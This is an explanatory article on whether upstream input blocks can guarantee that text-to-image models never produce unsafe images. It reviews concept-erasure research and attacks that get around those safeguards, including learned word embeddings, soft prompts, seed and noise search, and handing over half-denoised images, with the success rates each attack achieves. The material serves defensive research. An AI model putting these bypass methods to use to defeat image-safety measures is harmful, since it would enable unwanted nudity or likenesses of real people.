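# Can blocking inputs upstream guarantee that a generator cannot produce unsafe outputs?

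## The generator, its inputs and what a guarantee would have to say

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers who release such models usually want to prevent some pictures, such as sexual images or the likeness of a living person. Many of their safeguards are input blocks, which act on the module that reads the request and leave the generator, the module that produces the output, unchanged. For example, a filter may refuse prompts that contain certain words, or a developer may retrain the network that reads the prompt so that it turns a forbidden request into something harmless. Language models, which produce text, can have input blocks too.

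In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) retrained only the text-reading part of Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image model, because changes to the part that draws tend to spoil harmless pictures as well. The training moved the internal representations of 30,000 unsafe prompts away from their original positions and kept those of 30,000 safe prompts close to theirs. On four collections of unsafe prompts, the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in the images fell by about 99% on average. These results support the paper's description of harmful images as "much less likely" after retraining, but a guarantee would also have to cover prompts that nobody tested and inputs that are not prompts.

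### Three parts and two inputs

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A denoiser starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise step by step until a compressed picture remains. An image decoder then expands it into pixels in a single pass. The denoiser has most of the original system's parameters, about 860 million compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

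The text reaches the denoiser through cross-attention. The denoiser computes a query vector for each position in the half-finished picture. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from each text vector by multiplying the text vector by fixed matrices. For each query, it scores every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The matrix multiplication works for any vectors of the right length, even if no text encoder produced them, and this causes much of the trouble with input blocks.

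The random array, or initial noise, is a separate input. Two people who send the same prompt get different pictures because the system draws different noise for each. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no randomness between steps, the text vectors and the initial noise together determine the picture.

Newer models keep this design but replace some of its parts. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) recounts that Stable Diffusion reads prompts with CLIP, an encoder limited to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), while SD3 and FLUX combine CLIP with a larger encoder and Sana uses a small language model. In *Lens* (2026), a team at Microsoft put a frozen language model of 20 billion parameters in front of an image model of 3.8 billion. Lens also has a separate language model that rewrites the user's request before it reaches the encoder, and a developer could install an input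 block there too.

An embedding is a vector of real numbers that represents a word, a prompt or part of either inside a model. Embeddings occur at two points in a text encoder, and attacks differ in which they use. The encoder first looks up each token's word embedding in a table. Its remaining layers then process these word embeddings together and return a second set of embeddings, which steer the denoiser.

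A soft prompt bypasses the table because it consists of vectors that need not match any entry in the vocabulary. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few vectors in front of the ordinary input of a frozen language model and trained only those vectors until the model performed a task well. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues mostly could not interpret the vectors they found.

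Textual inversion applies a similar idea to pictures. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) took three to five photographs of an object and searched for a single new word embedding with which a frozen image model would reproduce that object. The aim was to let users put the invented word into ordinary sentences and get, for example, pictures of their own cat in new settings. The new embedding enters at the embedding table, so it still passes through the rest of the text encoder, whereas someone who writes the encoder's output directly skips the encoder.

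### The reachable set

The text encoder f maps a prompt p to the conditioning vectors c = f(p). The generator g(c, z), here the denoiser and the image decoder together, takes c and the initial noise z. If the sampler draws more randomness later, z can include that too. The unsafe set U contains the outputs that the safeguard should rule out.

An input block determines which vectors can arrive at the generator. Call their set C. For a prompt filter, C contains f(p) for every prompt p that the filter passes. For a retrained encoder f′, it contains f′(p) for every prompt whatever. With Z as the set of allowed noise arrays, the reachable set through the block is

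R = { g(c, z) : c in C, z in Z }.

The guarantee that an input block would ideally give is that R and U have no element in common.

Someone who can write c and z directly has a larger set to draw on:

W = { g(c, z) : c and z any real arrays of the right size }.

An input block can shrink R even to a single grey square without changing W, because the definition of W includes neither f nor C. Textual inversion reaches a set between R and W, because the attacker can choose any word embeddings but must still pass them through the encoder.

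The unsafe set U is hard to define precisely. Researchers rarely have a definition of an unsafe image that a computer could check, so they use a detector, and detectors differ. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) gave SD3.5 Large 1,000 prompts from a collection of explicit prompts. One detector flagged 24.3% of the images and another flagged 54.2%. The two detectors largely agree on which models are worse, but they don't classify the same images as unsafe, so a proof that a generator avoids one detector's unsafe set would not show that it avoids the other's.

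### Three conditions

A developer can prove that R avoids U if the following hold together:

- Every input that influences the generator passes through the block.
- The developer knows C, or at least some larger set that certainly contains it.
- For every c in that known set and every z in Z, the output g(c, z) lies outside U.

A system could be safe without anybody knowing C. But then nobody would be in a position to say so.

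Inputs that bypass the text are easy to overlook. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested models after concept erasure, which means changing a trained image model, or how it is run, so that it stops producing a chosen object, style or kind of content. One method, Unified Concept Editing, alters the weights through which the denoiser takes in the text vectors, so it works much like an input block although it sits inside the generator. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognized the erased concept in 4.4% of the edited model's images. When the unedited model worked on each image for 10 of its 50 steps and the edited model finished it, the figure rose to 62.1%, against 78.0% for the unedited model alone. The test favors the attacker, because the unfinished images already contained part of the concept, but it still demonstrates an input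 path that a block on text does not cover.

Knowledge of C is scarce for a different reason. An encoder limited to 77 tokens accepts finitely many prompts, so C is finite for a given encoder, but it is far too large to list. SafeText's training objective is an average over sampled prompts, from which little can be inferred about the worst member of C. A developer could instead enclose C in a simple region with known limits, for instance by clipping every coordinate of c to a fixed interval. The region is tractable, but safety is harder to guarantee because the generator must now be safe on every vector in the region, including many that no prompt produces.

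Safety for every allowed z is also hard to guarantee. Image models draw their initial noise from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so "every z" means every real array unless the system limits the noise. g also includes the generator's settings, such as the number of denoising steps. When Ziv and Sharif cut that number from 50 to 16 in an erased version of the model FLUX Dev, the share of flagged images rose from 8.2% to 10.0%. The increase is small, but it means a proof for one number of steps would not carry over to another.

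One could instead change g itself so that fewer inputs lead to U. Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that suppress the concept in the model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept improbable, resisted their searches well, and the concept appeared in only 0.6% of images after textual inversion. But the model then drew unrelated things recognizably only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for Unified Concept Editing. Changing g also gives up the main attraction of input blocks, which is that they leave g unchanged.

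### A generator with one number for each input

To illustrate the difference between R and W, suppose c and z are single numbers, g(c, z) = 2c + z, and every output above 4 is unsafe.

Suppose the block holds c to the interval [0, 1] and the system holds z to [−1, 1]. The smallest output is 2·0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2·1 + 1 = 3. The reachable set is therefore the interval [−1, 3], which stops one unit short of the unsafe region. Under these limits, no attacker can produce an unsafe output, whatever their time or resources.

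Suppose the attacker can write c directly and chooses c = 2. With z = 1, the output is 5, which is unsafe. The block would have rejected c = 2, but the attacker bypassed it. If the attacker controls the noise instead, any z above 2 gives an unsafe output even with c = 1, which the block allows. A bound on c alone therefore cannot guarantee safe outputs here.

In the next case, the block controls c again and the system draws z from a standard Gaussian distribution with no cut-off. At c = 1 an output is unsafe when z exceeds 2, which has a probability of about 2.3%. At c = 0.5 z would have to exceed 3, and the probability falls to about 0.13%. Unsafe outputs are now unlikely but no longer impossible. The difference is large for someone who can ask repeatedly, because a hundred independent draws at c = 1 produce at least one unsafe output with a probability of about 90%.

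Real models behave in much the same way. Ziv and Sharif made five images per prompt with different noise and counted a prompt as unsafe if the detector flagged any of them. For SD3.5 Large, the detector flagged 24.3% of single images and 52.4% of prompts. After erasure with a standard fine-tuning method, it flagged 8.2% and 26.5%. If every prompt carried the same risk, five independent draws would have given about 75% of prompts before erasure and 35% after. The measured figures are lower because some prompts yield flagged images repeatedly and others hardly ever do. An attacker who notices which prompts are promising will do better than these averages.

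"Hard to find" is a separate matter from both. Suppose the generator in the bounded case has a defect that adds 5 to its output when c falls inside a certain interval one billionth wide, somewhere in [0, 1]. If that interval lies near 0.7, outputs there are about 6.4 + z, which is unsafe for every allowed z. A tester who tries a million random values of c has roughly one chance in a thousand of hitting the interval, while someone who can read the formula for g sees it immediately. Each random trial is equally likely to hit the defect for either person, but finding it on purpose takes far less effort for the one who can read the formula. That effort can also drop suddenly when somebody publishes a better search method or the weights leak.

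Attacks mostly measure how hard it is to find an unsafe output. A successful search proves that the set it explored, whether R, W or another, contains one, but a failed search proves very little. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) made this point about attacks on image classifiers in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, where they noted that a heuristic search that finds nothing cannot establish that no bad input exists. They instead specify a set of inputs and compute upper and lower bounds on what the network can return for all of them, with a known margin of error. Lu and colleagues' tests of models with erased concepts show how misleading a failed search can be. The figure for Unified Concept Editing rose from 4.4% on ordinary prompts to 71.2% under textual inversion. In some other models, an optimized search failed to recover the concept, but adding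 random noise at each denoising step brought it back.

### What an attacker can write

Attackers are usually classified by what they can see. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, gives the standard terms: a black-box attacker sees only finished images, a gray-box attacker can also extract the intermediate results of the denoising, and a white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and source code. This access affects how much computation a search takes, because an attacker who knows the parameters can follow gradients instead of guessing. The set of reachable outputs, however, depends on which inputs the attacker can write.

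On a hosted service that accepts only text, the attacker writes p. The operator runs the encoder, the generator and any filters, so c is always the encoding of some piece of text. An input block has its best chance in this setting, but the user may still have some influence on the noise. According to Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images*, users of Imagen, Google's image service, can attach a seed from 1 to 2,147,483,647 to a request, and the same request with the same seed returns the same picture. The user cannot write z but can pick it from a list of about two billion. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe picture, and seeds behave like independent draws, roughly 2,000 seeds lead to one. Finding them is slow because each request returns only a few images, and Google also offers filters on both prompts and finished images. An output filter is separate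 from the input block and would need its own argument.

Some hosted services accept images as well as text. Adobe's documentation for its Firefly service describes two kinds of reference image, one for style and one for structure. The structure image sets the outline and depth of the result, and the user decides how closely the system should follow it. Rombach and colleagues had designed for different kinds of input from the beginning, with a separate encoder for each. A prompt filter doesn't check reference images. In the notation, the reference image is another argument to the generator, and the block has to cover it too. Pixels also suit an attacker's search better than words do, because an attacker can adjust a pixel value slightly but can't make a comparably small change to a word.

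Once the weights are released, an attacker can run f and g on their own machine, without the operator, and choose the inputs to each. This takes no special skill. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists ready-made text embeddings, initial noise and image embeddings as ordinary optional inputs, and the library has a function for loading textual inversion embeddings. Anyone who downloads the model can therefore set both c and z, so W is the relevant set. A retrained encoder like SafeText's offers little protection in this setting, because the unchanged generator responds to the old encoder's vectors as before.

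Research on erased models has tested these inputs roughly in order. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a progression from searches over prompts, to optimization of continuous embeddings, to visual probes that use no text. Studies of the embedding attacks usually forbid any change to the model's weights. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) impose this rule but give the attacker the weights, some example images of the erased concept and a fair amount of computing power. Without the rule, the attacker could trivially succeed by retraining the model on pictures of the erased concept. Because the weights stay fixed, any forbidden picture the attacker obtains was already in W when the developer released the model.

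## Learned word embeddings against seven concept erasure methods

In 2023 several research groups published concept erasure methods, and many of them released edited versions of Stable Diffusion. Most of these methods are designed to change the generator's weights, not to block its inputs. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", which introduced the method Erased Stable Diffusion, states that it can "permanently remove" a concept and that users cannot easily circumvent it because the change is in the weights.

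Pham and colleagues tested seven concept erasure methods and recovered erased concepts from all of them with learned word embeddings. They suspected that the methods amounted to input filtering, meaning that the edited models no longer responded to a concept's name but could still generate the concept. If they are right, editing a generator can have the same weakness as blocking its inputs, because other inputs can still produce the concept.

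### How two of the methods erase a concept

At each step, Stable Diffusion's denoiser predicts the noise in a half-finished picture, once with the user's text and once without any text. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the text pulls the picture. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the denoiser to go the opposite way when it receives the concept's name. Write ε(x, t) for the original prediction for the half-finished picture x at step t without text, and ε(x, c, t) for the prediction with the text vectors c. ESD trains a new denoiser ε* toward

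ε*(x, c, t) = ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)],

where the positive number η sets the strength. In theory this divides each picture's probability by a power of how well the concept's description fits it, so pictures that fit well become rare. The formula sets a target only for the c that encodes the concept's name, and whatever happens for other vectors is a side effect of the training. One variant, ESD-x, retrains only the cross-attention layers. Another, ESD-u, retrains the other layers.

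Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. A single calculation produces new versions of the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. The new matrices should map the vector for an erased concept, such as "Van Gogh", to the keys and values of something else, while changing those of a list of other concepts as little as possible. The calculation does not include any other vectors. Suppose K is one of the old matrices, K′ is its replacement and c is the vector for "Van Gogh". An attacker wants another vector c′ for which K′c′ is close to Kc. The denoiser has many such matrices and the same c′ must work for all of them, so an exact match is unlikely, but an approximate one may be enough to restore the concept.

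### The search for a new word

The attacker in this study has the access described earlier and also knows which erasure method the developer used. The search is textual inversion, run on the edited model. It takes an example picture of the erased concept, compresses it and adds random noise ε, which the attacker knows. The text encoder f reads a sentence p_v that contains the new word embedding v, and the edited denoiser predicts the noise. The search then adjusts v slightly to reduce the squared error. Over many repetitions it approaches

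v* = the v that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε*(x, f(p_v), t)‖²,

where x is now the noisy example and the average runs over the example pictures, the noise and the steps t.

The denoiser's original training minimized the same kind of error, but by adjusting the weights instead of the word's embedding. A word with a low error therefore makes the model likely to produce pictures like the examples.

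Two of the seven methods, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, needed a modified search. Both leave the model's weights unchanged and correct the denoiser's prediction at every step. Ordinary textual inversion failed against Negative Prompt, so Pham and colleagues included the correction in the search objective, and the search then found a word embedding that counteracted it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine could switch the correction off, so these two results matter more for a hosted service that accepts users' embeddings but runs the denoiser itself.

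### What the search recovered

Pham and colleagues erased ten easily recognized object classes, including churches, golf balls and French horns, and used an image classifier to check samples of 500 generated pictures. When the prompt named the object, the classifier recognized it in 77.9% of the unedited model's pictures. The table gives the averages for the edited models.

| Method | What it changes | Object named in the prompt | Learned word in the prompt |
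|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Weights | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | Weights | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | Each denoising step | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | Each denoising step | 23.0% | 79.5% |

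Results vary much more between individual classes than the averages do. French horns went from 0.4% to 99.4% under UCE, whereas churches stayed at 0.0% under Forget-Me-Not and chain saws reached only 2.0% under Selective Amnesia. Pham and colleagues' claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong for cases like the last two. They do note that a few edited models resisted the search, and that these models can also draw poor pictures for unrelated prompts. Other low figures can still mean almost complete recovery. Cassette players reached only 6.2% under ESD, but the unedited model reached just 6.4%.

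The search also recovered celebrities' faces. A celebrity detector recognized Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie in about 8% of the edited models' pictures when the prompt used their names, and in 67% when it used the learned words instead.

For artistic styles, 50 participants saw five real works by an artist and rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that another picture had the same style. Pictures from the edited models averaged 1.31 when prompted with the artist's name and 3.7 when prompted with a learned word. Pictures made with learned words also scored higher than those from the unedited model prompted with the artist's name, plausibly because the search fits each word to real examples of the artist's work. The learned word therefore carries some information of its own and does more than undo the edit.

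The nudity results call for similar caution. In pictures made from 4,703 test prompts, a detector counted about 100 exposed body parts for the unedited model, 26 on average for the edited models, and 171 for the edited models with a learned word. The fair comparison is between 26 and 171, which is a large difference. The count of 171 does not mean the edited models became worse than the original, because Pham and colleagues put the learned word in front of every test prompt but gave the unedited model the prompts alone, and many of those prompts do not mention nudity.

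### Why the results look like input filtering

All seven methods worked reasonably well when the prompt named the concept, but most failed when a learned word embedding replaced the name. A filter that checks for particular inputs would produce the same pattern. The learned words also worked in the original, unedited model, which Pham and colleagues illustrate with a word for Van Gogh's style learned on an edited model. If the edit had changed how the denoiser generates the style, there would be little reason to expect a word fitted to the edited model to work in the original. The transfer suggests that the two models process this word in much the same way and differ mainly in how they process the artist's name.

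The evidence concerns behavior and doesn't locate the concept in the weights, and example pictures for one style are weak support for a claim about seven methods. A guarantee, though, depends on behavior. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) states the usual aim of erasure as ensuring that, for every prompt in a chosen set, no possible output shows the concept. A guarantee would need the same condition to hold for every text vector that can reach the denoiser. Typical training doesn't ensure even the weaker condition because, like SafeText's, it only reduces an average error.

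Liu and Zhang also briefly retrained models after erasure and found that concepts erased by ESD and UCE came back. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) extends such attacks to FLUX, which has a different kind of denoiser, and reports average attack success rates for nudity of 50.5% on FLUX and 40.3% on Stable Diffusion. Attacks that change the weights are weaker evidence of what erasure left behind, because retraining can also teach a model something new.

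### The digit that a model never saw

Textual inversion raises the same doubt, because it was originally designed to introduce things that a model had never seen. Perhaps the learned word reintroduced each concept to the edited models from the example pictures. If so, its success would not be evidence about whether erasure had worked.

Pham and colleagues therefore trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using all ten digits for one and every digit except zero for the other. They then used textual inversion to look for a word for zero in each model, which worked much worse in the model trained without zeros. In a less controlled comparison on Stable Diffusion, textual inversion worked well for Sonic and Miles Morales, two film characters with many pictures in the training data. It worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, for whom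 a search of the training data found few or no pictures.

These checks make it less likely that the edited models got the erased concepts entirely from the learned words. But the checks are small, and their results are example pictures without scores. Handwritten digits are also far simpler than photographs. Like the missing zero, a user's cat is absent from the training data, yet Gal and colleagues got a model to draw such objects, presumably because a particular cat combines features the model has already learned. How well inversion works may depend on how far the new object is from anything in the training data.

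A control is even more important when the attacker searches the initial noise, which has far more numbers to adjust than a single word. *TINA+* (2026) reports that an unconstrained search can make even a randomly initialized model reproduce the target. Such a result is little evidence of what a model learned, but it still counts against a guarantee, because W contains the picture whether the model learned it in training or the attacker supplied most of it.

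### Removing training data

A model trained without any zeros is a different generator from one trained with them, so its W differs too. In principle, removing training data can therefore make some outputs impossible to produce, while blocking inputs leaves W unchanged and can only make those outputs harder to request.

In practice, the data are hard to clean. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a proposal to prevent abuse imagery by removing all pictures of children from training data, using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content. The best of more than 20 automated detectors missed about 6% of the pictures it should have removed, which leaves millions in a dataset of a billion or more. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but 12 prompts still gave a 95% chance of producing it.

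Even if the training data were perfectly cleaned, a model might still combine two harmless concepts it learned separately into something the developer wanted to exclude. *eval-unlearn* (2026) describes retraining on curated data as expensive, and as often ineffective because models can combine concepts in this way.

To study perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained. They tried its name and 20 written descriptions, each several times, and never got a picture of it. After they retrained part of the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains part of the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they also tried a scrambled name. That gave 85 successful outputs, but required retraining the text encoder too. Missing data stopped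 ordinary prompts but not an attacker who could change the weights. The experiment did not test the intermediate case of a learned word with the weights fixed, for which the digit model is the closest evidence.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained an image model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out paintings and drawings, and gave it a text encoder that had never seen pictures. The filter reduced the share of photographs with artwork in them from about 3% to 0.7%. After they trained a small add-on to the weights on about 20 paintings per artist, the model imitated the artists' styles better than Stable Diffusion did when prompted with the artists' names (0.34 against 0.22 on a measure of style similarity). But the missing data made a large difference when the weights were fixed. StyleAligned, a technique that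 copies the style of a reference picture without retraining, scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the model trained on photographs.

None of this proves that a model cannot produce a given output. Ideally, Creţu and colleagues would call a model secure if no prompt, noise or adaptation of the weights led to forbidden content, but they conclude that researchers cannot currently prove this because the theory of image models is too immature. They propose instead to estimate how long an attack would take, by adding the time needed to adapt the model to the time needed to generate enough pictures for a likely success. For a model with public weights, they want the adaptation to take about as much effort as training from scratch. The adaptations they tested took less than an hour.

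### Avoidance and removal

Removing data requires a new training run, so developers kept looking for edits that would erase a concept more thoroughly. By 2025 some of these edits resisted learned word embeddings well, and Lu and colleagues tried to explain why. Their explanation uses the earlier distinction between guidance-based avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept but may leave it able to draw that concept, and destruction-based removal, which suppresses the concept itself.

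They compared seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. The percentages below are classifier accuracies. The last column shows how well the edited models still generated concepts that the developer had not erased, so higher is better in that column and worse in the others.

| Method | Concept named | Learned word | Unfinished picture, 10 of 50 steps done | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
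| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the erased concept, but they differ when it uses learned word embeddings instead. The three that resist these embeddings best, with single-digit figures, score between 52% and 60% on unrelated concepts, while the other four score 70% or more. This doesn't prove that robust erasure must damage unrelated concepts, but none of the seven methods resists learned embeddings well without doing so.

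The term "input filtering" describes UCE and ESD-x much better than it describes gradient ascent. The methods also differed in what the models drew instead of the erased concept. As the edit grew stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one consistent alternative, while the ESD models drew many different things. (The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights the opposite way.) Lu and colleagues take a consistent alternative as a sign that the guidance still works and leads to the nearest thing the model can still draw. They concede that this test can misclassify a method, because avoidance can also yield a consistent alternative.

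The 0.6% for gradient ascent comes from a single search, textual inversion. UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimizes the prompt by other means, raised the figure to 6.5%, although textual inversion was the strongest test overall and did better against most of the other methods. A developer who had run only textual inversion would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

STEREO shows that resistance to one kind of input may not carry over to another. It alternates between searching for words that bring the concept back and erasing what they bring back. Words learned afterward brought the concept back only 6.3% of the time. But when the STEREO model finished images that the unedited model had begun, the concept appeared in 21.2% of cases if the unedited model had run the first 10 steps, and in 3.2% if it had run the first five. According to *VisualErase*, defenses of this kind still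 build their robustness around prompts and embeddings associated with the concept, which may explain the result. The same objection may apply to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar loop but retrains the text encoder. The *TINA* attack (2026) needs no text because it searches only the initial noise.

Lu and colleagues also had the edited models fill in a hole in the middle of pictures of the erased concept. The classifier then recognized the concept in 61.7% of the pictures completed by the gradient ascent model and 69.1% of those completed by the UCE model, against 77.7% for the unedited model. These figures may overstate how well the edited models can still produce the concept, because the hole covered only about a fifth of each picture and the classifier was given the whole picture. Much of a church,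 for example, remains visible around a hole that size. A fair baseline would be the classifier's accuracy with the hole left blank.

A second measure, which compares only the filled area with the concept's name, is more informative. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. The order roughly matches the other tests, except that task vectors, which had resisted learned words about as well as STEREO, scored 25.9 and filled in a recognizable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

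Finally, Lu and colleagues sketch an argument that bears on guarantees. If some half-finished pictures still lead the edited model to the concept, a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step has a positive probability of arriving near one of them, and so of producing the concept. The argument assumes that such half-finished pictures exist, which is disputed for the more destructive methods, and the probability could be far too small to matter. When they added extra noise and kept the best of 24 attempts for each prompt, the concept appeared in 21.9% of the chosen pictures for UCE and 1.1% for STEREO.

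### Censoring the learned word itself

The work so far treats the learned word as the attacker's tool, but it is also a product. People share word embeddings for particular objects and characters on sites such as Civitai, and others download them to use with their own copy of Stable Diffusion. In *THEMIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to limit what buyers can do with such a word. Their example is Intempo, a Spanish skyscraper that Stable Diffusion cannot draw by name but can draw with a learned word. The publisher wants buyers to be able to make paintings of the building but not fake pictures of it on fire.

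The publisher can't control the buyer's model, so the restriction has to be in the embedding. Wu and colleagues use a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, as a safeguard. They add a second term to the textual inversion objective. The usual first term makes the word produce the building. The second trains the embedding to produce an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot, when the sentence also contains a word from the publisher's blacklist, such as "burning". A weight balances the two terms.

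Wu and colleagues tested four kinds of misuse on two image models. One hundred people judged whether pictures matched prompts that combined the learned word with a forbidden one. With the protected embeddings, 95% to 100% of the pictures did not match, compared with 2% to 47% for ordinary embeddings, so in one test almost half the pictures failed to match even without protection. Misspelled versions of the forbidden words still triggered the backdoor in 89% to 95% of cases. When the researchers replaced the forbidden word with a newly learned one, the model produced the forbidden content, but the personalized subject disappeared from the picture.

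The protection depends on the publisher's list. An embedding has only around a thousand numbers, so with a long list the replacement pictures start to blend together and ordinary use suffers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their method prevents every unsafe case.

They also assume that buyers lack the pictures or the skill to train their own embedding. That may be true of a buyer who wants an obscure character, but the attacker in the study by Pham and colleagues can train one, and can find pictures of a famous building or a celebrity with an image search. This attacker doesn't need the published embedding, and its backdoor doesn't affect any other embedding the attacker trains.

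## Safety edits confined to the text encoder

Most of the erasure methods discussed so far change the denoiser. A stricter input block changes only the text encoder or the vectors it returns. The denoiser can still generate everything it could before, so safety depends entirely on which vectors reach it.

SafeText changes only the text encoder, but it trains the encoder on a fixed set of prompts, and its objective doesn't measure the denoiser's output. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more demanding method, AdvUnlearn, which includes the denoiser's predictions in the objective and searches for new harmful inputs throughout training.

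### Training against a simulated attacker

ESD trains a model to avoid a concept when it receives the concept's name, but attackers then find other inputs that still produce the concept. AdvUnlearn addresses this with adversarial training, a method from image classification. Before each update, it searches for an input that makes the current model produce the concept, then trains the model on that input.

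This puts one optimization problem inside another. Write ε₀(x, p, t) for the noise that the original model predicts in the half-finished picture x at step t when the prompt is p. Write ε_θ(x, p, t) for the prediction of the model under training, whose weights are θ, and q for the concept's name. The inner problem is to find

p* = the p close to q that minimizes the average of ‖ε_θ(x, p, t) − ε₀(x, q, t)‖².

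A small value means that the edited model responds to p as the original model did to a prompt naming the concept. The outer problem is to choose θ so that the ESD loss is small at p* instead of at q. Training alternates between the two problems for 1,000 rounds.

The simulated attacker optimizes a soft prompt, which need not correspond to real words, and places it before the concept's name. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the name with the optimized vector and adding the vector to the name, but both left the model easier to attack.

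With 30 search steps per round, each training round takes about 79 seconds on one graphics processor, and the whole training takes roughly 22 hours. Using a single search step per round cuts the total to less than three and a half hours, but raises the success rate of a later prompt attack from 21.13% to 28.87%.

Even the slow version guarantees nothing, because the inner search may miss an input that works better for the attacker.

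### Robustness and picture quality

Zhang and colleagues first applied adversarial training to the denoiser, the part that ESD normally retrains. They tested the result with UnlearnDiffAtk, which Lu and colleagues also used. This attack places a few optimized tokens in front of each prompt. Its success rate for nudity fell from 73.24% to 43.48%, but ordinary pictures became visibly worse.

They therefore added a term to the outer loss that penalizes changes on harmless prompts:

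loss = ESD loss at p* + γ · average of ‖ε_θ(x, r, t) − ε₀(x, r, t)‖²,

where r runs over 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" some object, and the positive number γ sets the weight of the new term. A language model had removed prompts that might lead to nudity. This precaution mattered, because the attack succeeded 38.03% of the time without it and 21.13% with it. Presumably some of the unfiltered prompts had told the model to preserve part of what it was supposed to lose.

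The table compares edits to the two parts. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower values are better in both numerical columns.

| Edit | Part retrained | Prompt attack, nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training only | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
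| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the denoiser, the quality term restored image quality but removed much of the added robustness. AdvUnlearn achieved far better robustness at about the same FID when applied to the text encoder instead. Zhang and colleagues also preferred the encoder because it has fewer parameters, so training converges sooner, and because they hoped that one safe encoder would work with several image models. Earlier research had suggested, too, that the encoder determines much of a picture's content.

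Applying plain ESD to the text encoder gives the lowest attack success rate of all, but it also badly degrades ordinary images (FID 59.10). An encoder can be hard to attack simply because it garbles every request.

A developer can set the weight γ to favor either performance on harmless prompts or resistance to attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, a score for how well pictures match harmless prompts rose from 0.282 to 0.300, compared with 0.311 for the unedited model, but the attack's success rate also rose, from 13.18% to 36.63%. They chose a γ of 0.3 for nudity.

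AdvUnlearn did better on narrower concepts. The prompt attack succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style (36% for ESD) and 4% to 14% of the time for four kinds of object. Retraining the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required retraining many layers, perhaps because a style or an object depends mostly on a few words, while many different words can suggest nudity.

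### Putting the old encoder back

An encoder trained with Stable Diffusion v1.4 also protected other models that use the same kind of encoder, without further training. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative, it reduced the success rate of the prompt attack from 95.74% to 16.20%. The rate fell from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, which are both less similar to v1.4. The encoder returns the same vectors in every case, but each denoiser turns them into different pictures. The encoder's safety therefore depends on the generator, and a developer would have to test each combination.

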